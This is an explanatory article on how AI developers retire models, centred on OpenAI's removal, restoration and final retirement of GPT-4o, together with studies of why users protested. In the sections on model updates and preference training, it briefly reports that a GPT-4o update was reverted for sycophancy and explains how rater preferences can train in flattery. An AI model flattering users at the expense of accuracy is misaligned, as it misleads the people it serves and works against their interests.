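# User attachment and the retirement of AI models

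## How AI models are retired and what can outlast them

Companies that run AI chatbots regularly withdraw older models as they release new ones. The industry calls this retirement, which means ending access to a model, whether in a consumer product or in the interface that programmers use. A deprecation announces a retirement in advance, usually with a date. Some users have become so emotionally attached to a particular model that they feel its withdrawal as the loss of something nothing else can replace, and some of them have fought to keep it. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which the American company OpenAI released in May 2024 and offered in its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and retired it there in February 2026.

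A chatbot that someone has talked to for a year has several parts, some controlled by the developer and others by the user. Retiring the model does not remove them all.

### The parts of a companion

A hypothetical ChatGPT subscriber, Ana, talks every evening to a companion she has named Wren, which runs on a model called GPT-4o. A model is a trained AI system, identified by its weights, which are the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to a given text. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. OpenAI has kept GPT-4o's weights private, so Ana can use the model only as long as OpenAI offers it. The weights contain nothing about her, since her conversations do not change them as she talks and every other user of that version is served by the same weights.

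The text saved in Ana's ChatGPT account makes Wren hers. In her custom instructions, a settings field, Ana has written that the companion's name is Wren, that it should be dry and affectionate, and that it should never answer in bullet points. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these instructions apply to all of a user's chats, and Plus subscribers can write up to 5,000 characters. ChatGPT has also saved memories of her sister's name, the old dog, and a running joke about a neighbour. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the app stores these separately from the chat history, so a saved memory can outlast the conversation it came from. Another setting lets ChatGPT draw on past chats directly.

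OpenAI also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before anything the user types, and lets Ana pick a base style such as Friendly or Cynical. OpenAI calls this style a "personality" and warns that a saved memory can weaken or override it, so a note that Ana prefers serious answers could weaken the Friendly style. When she sends a message, the app combines it with the instructions and any memories that seem relevant, and GPT-4o replies to the combined text.

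Wren is a persona, the character a user meets in conversation. Weights, instructions, memory and chat history together produce it. Wren's dry warmth is a trait, a recurring feature of behaviour that quite different models can share.

A persona can change while the underlying model stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the change as an update to the system prompt. A model's weights can also change while its name stays the same. The same notes list six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between August 2024 and April 2025. Some of these may have been slight, but the January 2025 update moved the end of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, which a new system prompt could not have done. OpenAI reversed the last of the six after four days because of sycophancy,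 which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. If Ana had started using GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, she would have talked to several versions of it under the same name by the following spring.

OpenAI provides snapshots, which are dated versions of a model that do not change, for people who need a model to stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* lists three, from May, August and November 2024. These snapshots are for programmers, and Ana could not choose among them in ChatGPT.

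### Access through the app and through the API

In an app such as ChatGPT, the developer decides which models appear in the menu and supplies everything around them, including the memory system and the record of past chats. An application programming interface, or API, lets other people's software use the models directly. A program sends OpenAI a request that names a model and supplies the text to work from, and OpenAI returns the reply and charges by the amount of text. Firms can build their own products on the API, including companion apps, and a user with modest programming skills could rebuild Wren there. The API has no exact equivalent of custom instructions, but OpenAI points programmers to system messages for a similar effect, and its *Shaping your agent's personality* explains how to define a character with them. Ana would have to copy over the memories herself.

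The two kinds of access end on different timetables. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, it made no change to the API at that time. For the API, OpenAI distinguishes three lifecycle states:

- Active: programmers can use the model, and OpenAI has not announced its retirement.
- Deprecated: OpenAI has announced the retirement, but the model works until its shutdown date.
- Shutdown: the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API.

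Different versions of GPT-4o have passed through these states at different times. Besides the dated snapshots, the API offered chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* identifies as the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI could point that name to a newer version. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes a current counterpart that works the same way for newer models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 17 February 2026 for chatgpt-4o-latest, four days after GPT-4o left the app, and 23 October 2026 for the May 2024 snapshot. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI deprecated the two remaining snapshots of the text model, with shutdown due on 14 January 2027.

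OpenAI released its March 2025 update to the API as chatgpt-4o-latest and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model within weeks, but none of the three listed snapshots is later than November 2024. The GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew in the second half of 2025 therefore seems to have left the API within days of leaving the app. After that, anyone in Ana's position could use only older versions of GPT-4o through the API.

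### What survives each kind of ending

When an app switches to a new model, nearly all the text stays in place. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations and projects continued on GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.4, and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose) moved automatically to the closest newer model. Custom instructions apply to all chats, and OpenAI's description of memory doesn't tie saved memories to a particular model. So after the swap Wren still has its name, and the sister and the dog still come up. But a different model now writes the replies from that text, and it may differ in rhythm, in how readily it jokes or agrees, and in what it refuses. Ana can push it towards the old manner with stronger instructions or with the settings for warmth and enthusiasm. That may be enough if she mostly valued the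 shared history, but if she valued the way Wren talked, she may feel that she is talking to someone else who has Wren's notes.

Suppose Ana has instead rebuilt Wren through the API on the November 2024 snapshot. When that snapshot shuts down, her program, instructions and logs are still on her own computer and will work with another model, but requests to the old one fail. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples, would not prevent this, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the models they are based on. However, OpenAI may in some cases provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, by arrangement with its sales team. This is more an offer to businesses than to someone like Ana, but it shows that a shutdown need not involve destroying anything. The three lifecycle states describe access, and a model that no customer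 can reach may still exist as files on the developer's machines.

Deleting a model's weights is much more final than retiring it, because a developer can bring a retired model back exactly as it was while a copy of the weights exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company lasts, so that it retains this option. Once every copy is deleted, nobody can run the model again, and repeating the training would in practice produce different weights and a somewhat different model. Ana's instructions, memories and logs would survive the deletion. A developer could train a new model on similar conversations, and it might well have Wren's dry warmth, but it would still be a different model.

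A developer can fully retire a model only if it holds the only copies. When a company publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, other people can run the model on their own hardware, even after the company stops offering it.

### Why developers retire models

The most obvious reason to retire a model is cost. A company that serves a model has to keep its weights loaded on expensive chips, called GPUs, even if few requests come. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that it retires old models to free capacity for new releases. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it again cited cost and complexity in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI has been less direct,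 but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025, takes "a lot of GPUs" to run, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

A shorter list of models also makes a product simpler. In August 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a single system that would switch automatically between ways of answering, so users would not have to choose. In April 2026, it said a round of API deprecations was partly meant to help programmers pick the right model. Companies also retire older models to concentrate on newer ones. In its GPT-4o announcement, OpenAI wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use.

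Low use deserves some caution as a reason for retiring a model, because the developer partly determines how much a model is used. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire two more models from ChatGPT, o3 and GPT-4.5, and cited their limited use. At that point only paying users could reach either model, and only through the model settings. Since most customers could not open these models, their low use shows little about how many would want them.

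The remaining reason to retire a model is safety. An older model may lack protections that its successors have, and it remains a liability while the public can use it. OpenAI says it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, and it reserves the right to shorten notice periods when safety or compliance requires it. However, it did not give safety as a reason when it announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT.

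### Preference training

Some of Wren's warmth was there before Ana wrote any instructions, and preference training is a likely source of it. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing, so it can imitate many styles but doesn't favour a helpful or friendly one. Preference training then adjusts the model towards responses that people, or a learned scoring model, rate highly. In a common version, raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a scoring model, which assigns each reply a number *r* such that the probability of a rater choosing reply A over reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). If the scores are equal, the odds are even, and if A scores two points higher, raters should choose it about 88% of the time. The language model then generates new replies, the scoring model rates them,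 and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Other versions skip the scoring model and adjust the weights directly from the raters' choices. No version requires anyone to specify warmth as a goal. If raters choose the warmer reply somewhat more often, the model becomes warmer, and the same holds for flattery.

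Ordinary users can influence this process too. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it reported that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version, but admitted that it could not easily say how the replies differed. It said its team constantly revised the model based on user feedback and other tests. Personal accounts also have a setting that lets OpenAI use chats and remembered information to improve its models. Ana's evening chats with Wren could therefore have been used to train the models that came after GPT-4o, although permission to use them is no evidence that they had any effect.

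Her attachment might therefore affect both OpenAI's decision whether to keep running the old weights and the training of whatever replaces them. Can users' attachment preserve a model, or its traits, when the developer plans otherwise?

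## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, after 451 days as ChatGPT's default model, by independent researcher Yiwen Wu's count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. Many of them had never picked a model from the menu, so the ChatGPT they were used to talking to was GPT-4o.

### Five days in August 2025

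According to OpenAI's release notes, eight older models, including GPT-4o, would disappear from an account as soon as it received the new GPT-5, and old chats would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that ChatGPT users got no deprecation period, while programmers kept the old models in the API.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the company had wanted to simplify the choice of models. Willison thought the old menu was notoriously bad because it left many people using the year-old default, unaware of what newer models could do. OpenAI was also worried about GPT-4o itself. Shortly before the launch, it had written that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though Turley gave simplicity as the reason for the removal.

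Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some people who had lost a working routine and others who had lost a persona they were fond of. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Another user, whom Willison quoted, relied on the model for creative collaboration and roleplay and found GPT-5 too different to work with. The component that chooses which version of GPT-5 should answer had also broken on launch day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Some of the first day's anger was therefore about a faulty product rather than attachment to the old model.

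The next day, Friday 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit at about noon California time that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". He made the same offer on X that day, in a post that Willison (2025) copied in full. Altman's posts are from the 8th, but Platformer puts the concession on the Sunday, and the Japanese site ASCII.jp puts it on 9 August, which it already was in Japan.

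The return was partial at first. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that subscribers had to turn on a setting called "show legacy models" to find GPT-4o, and Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025) reported that free users could not access older models. When someone asked for GPT-4.1 as well, Altman answered that it would take "enough demand" from Plus subscribers.

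OpenAI fully restored GPT-4o for paying users on Tuesday 12 August, five days after removing it. Altman announced that the model was back in the menu by default, and VentureBeat listed the plans covered, from Plus at $20 a month to the business and education tiers. Another setting brought back o3 and GPT-4.1. Altman also made a promise about GPT-4o that campaigners later held against him: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

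On the same day, Turley told the technology site The Verge that "not continuing to offer 4o, at least in the interim, was a miss". *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025) reported that he was surprised by the "level of attachment" people had to the model and said OpenAI would give warning before it removed others. Altman similarly described the mistake as "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows". Both men conceded that OpenAI had moved too fast, but neither said that GPT-4o should stay for good. Altman had said from his first post that its future would depend on usage. He also promised a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o" (*OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash*, TechBriefly, 2025). The protest had won a postponement for paying customers and a promise of notice.

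### Routing away from GPT-4o

From September 2025, choosing GPT-4o in the menu no longer guaranteed an answer from GPT-4o. On 2 September OpenAI announced a router that could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. According to Wu, OpenAI said this could happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". Towards the end of the month, users noticed that emotional messages to GPT-4o were being answered differently. On 27 September Turley explained on X that OpenAI was testing a safety system that might switch models mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system worked message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

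Suppose Ana, the subscriber with the companion called Wren, spends an evening joking with GPT-4o and then writes that her dog has died. GPT-5 might answer that message, and GPT-4o might answer again when she starts talking about dinner. Wren would keep its name and memories, so a change of tone might be the only sign of the switch.

OpenAI presented the router as a way to treat such moments with extra care. The Decoder noted that its scope had widened, since OpenAI had first described it as a safeguard for "acute distress" and Turley now spoke of sensitive or emotional topics in general. On 3 October OpenAI changed the router to send conversations with signs of distress to GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, whenever the user had selected a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress and said that it now handled such questions as well as the slower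 reasoning model did.

This meant that people who used GPT-4o as a confidant lost access to it in the conversations they most wanted it for. They started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o. Some suspected a different motive. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), one user claimed to have screenshots of harmless prompts that GPT-5 had answered, and concluded that OpenAI was saving resources. Such screenshots could be evidence that the router made mistakes or rerouted a wide range of prompts, but not of the reason. Turley's explanation was the only response the campaign got, and the routing continued.

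### From the API notice to the retirement

The first sign of an end date for GPT-4o came on 18 November 2025, when OpenAI told programmers that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, on 17 February 2026. VentureBeat, which gave the date as 16 February, reported that the model had relatively low API use. GPT-4o also cost programmers twice as much as the newer GPT-5.1 for input text and the same for output, so they had little commercial reason to keep using it. A spokesperson said the decision applied only to the API and that OpenAI had no announced schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

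Ten weeks later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. The date was four days before the API shutdown, so OpenAI may have planned the two together, though it didn't say so. It explained GPT-4o's retirement separately, writing that it had brought the model back because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as "creative ideation" and preferred its conversational style and warmth. OpenAI now considered that need met. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had taken account of the feedback, that users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

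Fifteen days is hard to describe as "plenty of notice". OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3 when it retired those less contested models from ChatGPT later in 2026. Subscribers did know that GPT-4o might not last, because Altman had said in August 2025 that its stay depended on usage. But in November the company was still telling reporters that it had no date to announce.

The protest was larger this time, at least on X. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the February retirement, above its August level. A petition on Change.org passed 20,000 signatures. Users posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and filled the comments on one of Altman's livestreams. In China, where reaching ChatGPT requires a virtual private network, users organised online, and some reportedly wrote to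 OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which relayed a Wired report.

OpenAI kept to its retirement date except for Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, who could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change. OpenAI explained that they ran on models with a similar base to GPT-4o, not on the text model it was retiring. Programmers could still call the older dated snapshots, but critics cited by National Herald found these less rewarding to talk to than chatgpt-4o-latest.

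### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-4o was no longer needed was the daily-use figure of 0.1%. The company didn't say how many people that was or whom it counted as a user. Press reports put the number at 800,000, which is 0.1% of the roughly 800 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week, but a daily share doesn't translate directly into a weekly total. If 400 million people opened ChatGPT on an average day, 0.1% of them would be 400,000. If the typical GPT-4o user also chose it on only two days out of seven, the number of different people using it over time would be about 400,000 ÷ (2/7), or 1.4 million. Both inputs are invented, but they show that the true number could be well below or well above 800,000 without contradicting OpenAI.

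Campaigners raised two other objections in a petition they started on 2 February. They said that free users couldn't select GPT-4o, and that for months ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back manually.

The point about free users is sound if OpenAI's "users" means everybody, as it seems to. If one user in twenty paid, and paying and free users were equally likely to open the app on a given day, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of the paying users who had the option, which is still a small minority but twenty times the published share.

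How much the switching lowered the count depends on what OpenAI recorded. The word "choosing" suggests that it counted menu selections, in which case messages diverted by the safety router would make no difference, because the user had still chosen GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted replies instead, a user would drop out of the day's figure only if the router had diverted all of their messages. The indirect effects could be larger. Some people will have accepted the default because going back took effort, and others may have given up on GPT-4o once it stopped answering the messages they cared about.

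GPT-4o was the default for most ChatGPT users until August 2025, so much of its decline followed from OpenAI's decision to replace it. Altman had tied how long the model would stay to its usage, which depended on the price, default and routing that OpenAI controlled. This doesn't support the idea that GPT-4o had a large hidden following, because under any plausible correction to the figure, the great majority of users had moved on and weren't going out of their way to return. The figure is good evidence that few people sought the model out under those conditions, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many would have used it if OpenAI had offered it on equal terms.

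### What campaigners asked for next

The campaign continued after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards, several hundred paper cranes and printed messages from users about how the model had helped them. In March campaigners published the *#keep4o EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026), which provides email templates in German, English and French for complaints under the European Union's directive on digital content and services.

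The main petition has lasted longest. It dates from April 2025, before the first removal, and asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in both ChatGPT and the API. By 11 October 2026 it had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an account of the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). TechRadar's *« On l'a perdu »* had reported nearly 21,000 just after the retirement, so the petition gained only about 3,000 in the next eight months.

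In the petition of 2 February, some campaigners instead asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research, so that others could preserve and study the model. The petition had only 472 signatures by October, about a fiftieth of the main petition's total. Publicity may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that most people who missed GPT-4o wanted to talk to it in an app, and published weights would have helped them only once somebody else had built and paid for a service.

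In late July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the weights of one specific version, from March 2025, under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. The choice of version makes sense because none of the dated snapshots preserves it. The coalition's safety argument is weaker. It cited OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. That report came out seven months before the March 2025 version, and those ratings do not cover the emotional manipulation that families and users were alleging in lawsuits against OpenAI by July 2026.

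The coalition also asked OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights, even if it hadn't decided whether to publish them. On 7 October 2026, an individual campaigner, BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI publish them as "archival" open weights. He asked only for the trained model, without the training data, methods or internal tools, and compared this to wanting a finished dish without the recipe. He complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o too valuable ever to release, even though it considered the model obsolete enough to retire.

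量子位 describes a campaign that asked for less and less, starting with the model's return, then an end to substitutes, then open weights, and finally a promise not to delete it. For OpenAI, only the last of these is plainly a smaller demand, since storing a model costs little compared with running it and the company would keep full control. Returning GPT-4o to the menu would cost money, but OpenAI could reverse the decision at any time. Publishing the weights would save OpenAI the cost of serving the model, but it could never take them back, and competitors could study them. Anthropic had promised not to delete its own models in November 2025. According to 量子位, OpenAI had answered none of these demands by October 2026, and the model's return in August 2025 was the campaign's only victory.

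### The last snapshots in the API

GPT-4o's text model is now available only through dated snapshots in the API, and OpenAI is ending that access too. The table compares the notice OpenAI gave at each step.

| Version of GPT-4o | Notice | End of access | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ChatGPT, first removal | None | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest (API) | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
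| In ChatGPT, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| May 2024 snapshot (API) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| August and November 2024 snapshots (API) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

The last of these periods is about half what OpenAI's policy suggests. On the page that lists the shutdown, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable, and three months for specialised variants. It doesn't explain why the two snapshots get three months. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini received the same notice on the same day, so the shorter period doesn't seem to be aimed at GPT-4o in particular.

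The schedule still showed 14 January 2027 after OpenAI added further notices on 10 November 2026. OpenAI recommends a newer model, gpt-6-luna, as a replacement. It is also shutting down the speech and transcription models that carry the GPT-4o name, on dates between 6 January and 26 February 2027.

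## What attachment to a model is, and how much of the protest it explains

OpenAI's Nick Turley said in August 2025 that the "level of attachment" to GPT-4o had surprised him, but people wanted the model back for different reasons. Some had lost a companion, some had lost a tool that suited their work, and some objected to a company removing something they had paid for. A developer could therefore satisfy only some of them by offering a good enough replacement.

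### Attachment and its rivals

Attachment to a model is an emotional bond with that particular model, or with a persona that runs on it. An attached user feels the end of the model or persona as a loss that a substitute does not make up for. Users can write the same angry post for several other reasons, but those complaints would need a different remedy.

A user who has built work routines around a model loses time when it is retired, but any model that can do the job is good enough once those routines work again. Someone who prefers the model's style would be just as happy with another that wrote the same way. Habit makes a new model feel wrong at first, but the feeling fades with use. People can also be angry at the company's decision to take away a choice without caring much for the model.

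Suppose a novelist has spent a year learning which prompts get good dialogue from GPT-4o, and her characters sound wrong to her when GPT-5 writes them. OpenAI then offers her a newer model whose dialogue she can't tell from GPT-4o's in a blind comparison. If she takes it and gets on with the book, she had depended on GPT-4o for her work and liked its style, and she needed a few weeks to adjust to its retirement. If she still feels that the book has lost its co-author, she was also attached to the model.

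Ana's grief for her companion Wren looks like a clear case of attachment, but she could have been attached to the persona or to Wren as GPT-4o produced it. If she soon feels that she is talking to Wren again on a newer model, her bond was with the persona, which survived the retirement. If she never does, her bond was with the GPT-4o version, and nothing OpenAI still offers in the app could replace it.

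A subscriber who never used GPT-4o, and so has no bond with it, might still think OpenAI shouldn't force paying customers off a model. Putting GPT-4o back in the menu would fully satisfy him, even if he never selected it, and decent notice with a refund might do nearly as well.

The novelist, Ana and this subscriber could all post "Bring back 4o!" for different reasons, and many people have more than one. In the first week after a removal, other people can't tell a passing habit from a lasting bond, and the user may not be able to either. Researchers who study the protest through posts can only count how often people express attachment, because they can't offer each poster a substitute and see how they respond.

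### What people posted in the first days

Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X, from 381 accounts, that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. The paper, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, was written for CHI, a leading academic conference on how people use computers. Two researchers read every post and marked it against ten codes, such as treating the model as a companion or relying on it for productivity. About 27% of the posts expressed what Lai calls relational attachment and 13% expressed "instrumental dependency". Each figure includes the 6% of posts that expressed both.

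Less of the instrumental share concerns work than the label suggests. Lai counted only 55 posts about productivity, under 4% of the total. Most of the rest of the share seems to come from 143 posts coded as "personal relevance", in which users felt that the model respected, validated or understood them. Those posts are arguably closer to attachment than to workflow. Some posts can't be sorted clearly into either group. One user described GPT-4o as "my partner in my creative business" and then complained of a huge blow to that business.

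The 27% may be a little high. Lai writes that a post counted under a code only if both coders had assigned it, but the published totals match the first coder's totals for all ten codes. The second coder found companionship in about 17% of posts, compared with 22.5% for the first.

None of the ten codes covers anger at losing a choice, so Lai measured it separately with word lists. Lai scored each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, giving the top score to posts with words such as "forced" or "dictated". A second list covered words about rights, such as "consent" and "democracy". Of the 31 posts with the top score, 51.6% also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. The language of grief and betrayal was about as common in the top group (13%) as in the lowest (14%).

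With only 31 posts in the group, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 35% to 68% if the posts were independent. Even the low end of that range is well above 15%. The word lists are a bigger worry. Lai kept them separate so that the same words would not count on both sides, but one of the examples of coercive language is "removed without consent", and "consent" is on the rights list. A handful of posts with that phrase could account for much of the difference.

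The lists also missed most complaints about lost choice. Lai had the posts scored by hand as a check, and the reported accuracy figures imply that readers found an explicit complaint of this kind in roughly 340 posts (23%), while the lists found 72. On these numbers, complaints about lost choice were about as common as expressions of relational attachment (27%), though some posts will have expressed both, as in "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

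Lai explains the anger about choice through reactance, a theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back, and they tend to resist a restriction more when someone openly imposes it. If reactance drove much of the August protest, a gentler retirement should have provoked less protest. OpenAI did give fifteen days' notice before the February 2026 retirement, but the protest on X was larger. This counts somewhat against reactance as the main explanation, although campaigners thought Altman had promised much more notice, which gave them a new complaint about procedure.

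Attachment appears much more often in Japanese posts than in English ones. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all from X. Naito found them by searching for terms such as "4o" instead of relying on the campaign's hashtag. Emotional attachment was the main content of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted OpenAI or criticised how it ran the platform.

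Naito attributes the gap to culture, on the theory that people in Japan tend to define themselves more through their relationships than people in Western countries do. This remains a guess, because Naito didn't measure how the posters saw themselves. The comparison uses language as a stand-in for culture, and people who discuss ChatGPT on X in Japanese may simply be a different sort of user. The coding may also have widened the gap, because Naito put posts with an ambiguous emotional tone in the more emotional category, and these were more common in Japanese. The second coder was GPT-5, the model that had just replaced GPT-4o. These problems probably don't account for a difference of 40 percentage points, but they make the exact figures unreliable.

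### Reasons over eight months

Attachment is less dominant in the longer, eight-month collection. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify its 61,846 posts, which came from 6,270 accounts and were written in 38 languages. About 40% of the posts that made sense on their own gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each of these could count towards at most two reasons. Among the posts that gave a reason, the most common was trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship (36.7%), followed by the model's style and the quality of its replies (30.6%), users' rights (29.3%) and the lack of an equivalent (28.2%).

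These categories don't neatly separate attachment from the other explanations. Wu's relational category includes people who simply trusted the model or felt safe with it. Feeling that nothing can replace the model is part of being attached to it, but the novelist would give the same reason if she only wanted her dialogue back. The combinations of reasons are more informative. Only 11% of the posts that praised GPT-4o's style gave no other reason, and 42% also mentioned the relationship. Rights were the reason most often given alone, in 34% of the posts that mentioned them. Some posters therefore seem to have objected for much the same reason as the subscriber who never used the model, though a person who writes only about rights in one post may write about grief in the next.

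The differences between style, rights and the lack of an equivalent are too small to rank the three. Wu's reliability checks are still preliminary. One person has independently recoded 200 posts, and agreement with the majority classification by five AI models was moderate for relationships, style and rights, at around 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The share of posts that express attachment depends heavily on which posts a researcher counts and how:

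| Study | Posts | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English, 6–14 August 2025 | A bond with the model or companionship from it | 27% |
| Naito | 76 in English, 8–9 August 2025 | Emotional attachment as the main content | 38% |
| Naito | 74 in Japanese, 8–9 August 2025 | Emotional attachment as the main content | 78% |
| Wu | 22,879 that gave a reason, August 2025 to March 2026 | Trust, emotional support or a relationship as a reason | 37% |
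| Wu | All 57,419 that made sense on their own, same period | Trust, emotional support or a relationship as a reason | 15% |

In every count outside the Japanese sample, attachment appears in a minority of posts. This is hard to reconcile with reading the whole protest as grief, though *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) leans towards that reading. The paper tested the campaign's complaint that GPT-4o's successors were "cold" and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. It also suggests that research on AI companions supports interpreting the protest as grief driven by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But a newer model could score as well on empathy and still differ in humour, rhythm or the quality of its fiction, and a novelist who noticed this would be making a rational assessment.

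### What a hashtag leaves out

Posts with the hashtag #keep4o can show why campaigners wanted the model, but not how many users were attached to it, because people who were glad to see GPT-4o go, or who switched to GPT-5 and thought no more about it, had no reason to use the hashtag. The 6,270 accounts Wu studied equal less than 1% of even the 800,000 remaining GPT-4o users in a rough press estimate, and some of those accounts may belong to people who never used the model.

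A few prolific accounts also strongly affect any count of posts. In Lai's sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. If two or three of the busiest posters were grieving for a companion, their repeated posts would raise the relational share without any increase in the number of people who were attached.

Posters also choose arguments for an audience. Nearly two-fifths of the replies in Lai's sample went to Sam Altman, and someone trying to persuade a chief executive might well write about consumer rights instead of heartbreak. Ridicule is another reason to keep quiet about a bond. In Wu's data, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional, or to similar slurs. On the other hand, grief attracts sympathy, so a person who mostly missed a good writing tool may have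 copied the language of mourning from other posters. Wu therefore treats the reasons as public justifications and makes no claim about private motives.

Better evidence about ordinary users predates the dispute. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) was a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 people in November 2024. They concentrated on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and compared the heaviest users with a random sample. Most users talked to it neutrally or practically, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Only a minority regarded ChatGPT as a friend, even among the heaviest users. But both groups were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heavy users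 reported only slightly more distress.

The survey relied on volunteers who answered a pop-up, and it asked about ChatGPT as a whole, not about one model. Still, it suggests that many more users dislike a change of personality than feel they have lost a friend. This would fit a protest in which much of the intensity came from a small number of attached users, while many others disliked the change for ordinary reasons.

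### What produces attachment

Unlike users' posts, experiments can show whether a model's behaviour causes attachment or whether people prone to attachment choose warm models, because the researchers decide which model each person talks to.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other half of the OpenAI–MIT project, a trial of GPT-4o itself. The researchers asked 981 people to use the model for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. A questionnaire measured emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) on a scale from 1 to 5.

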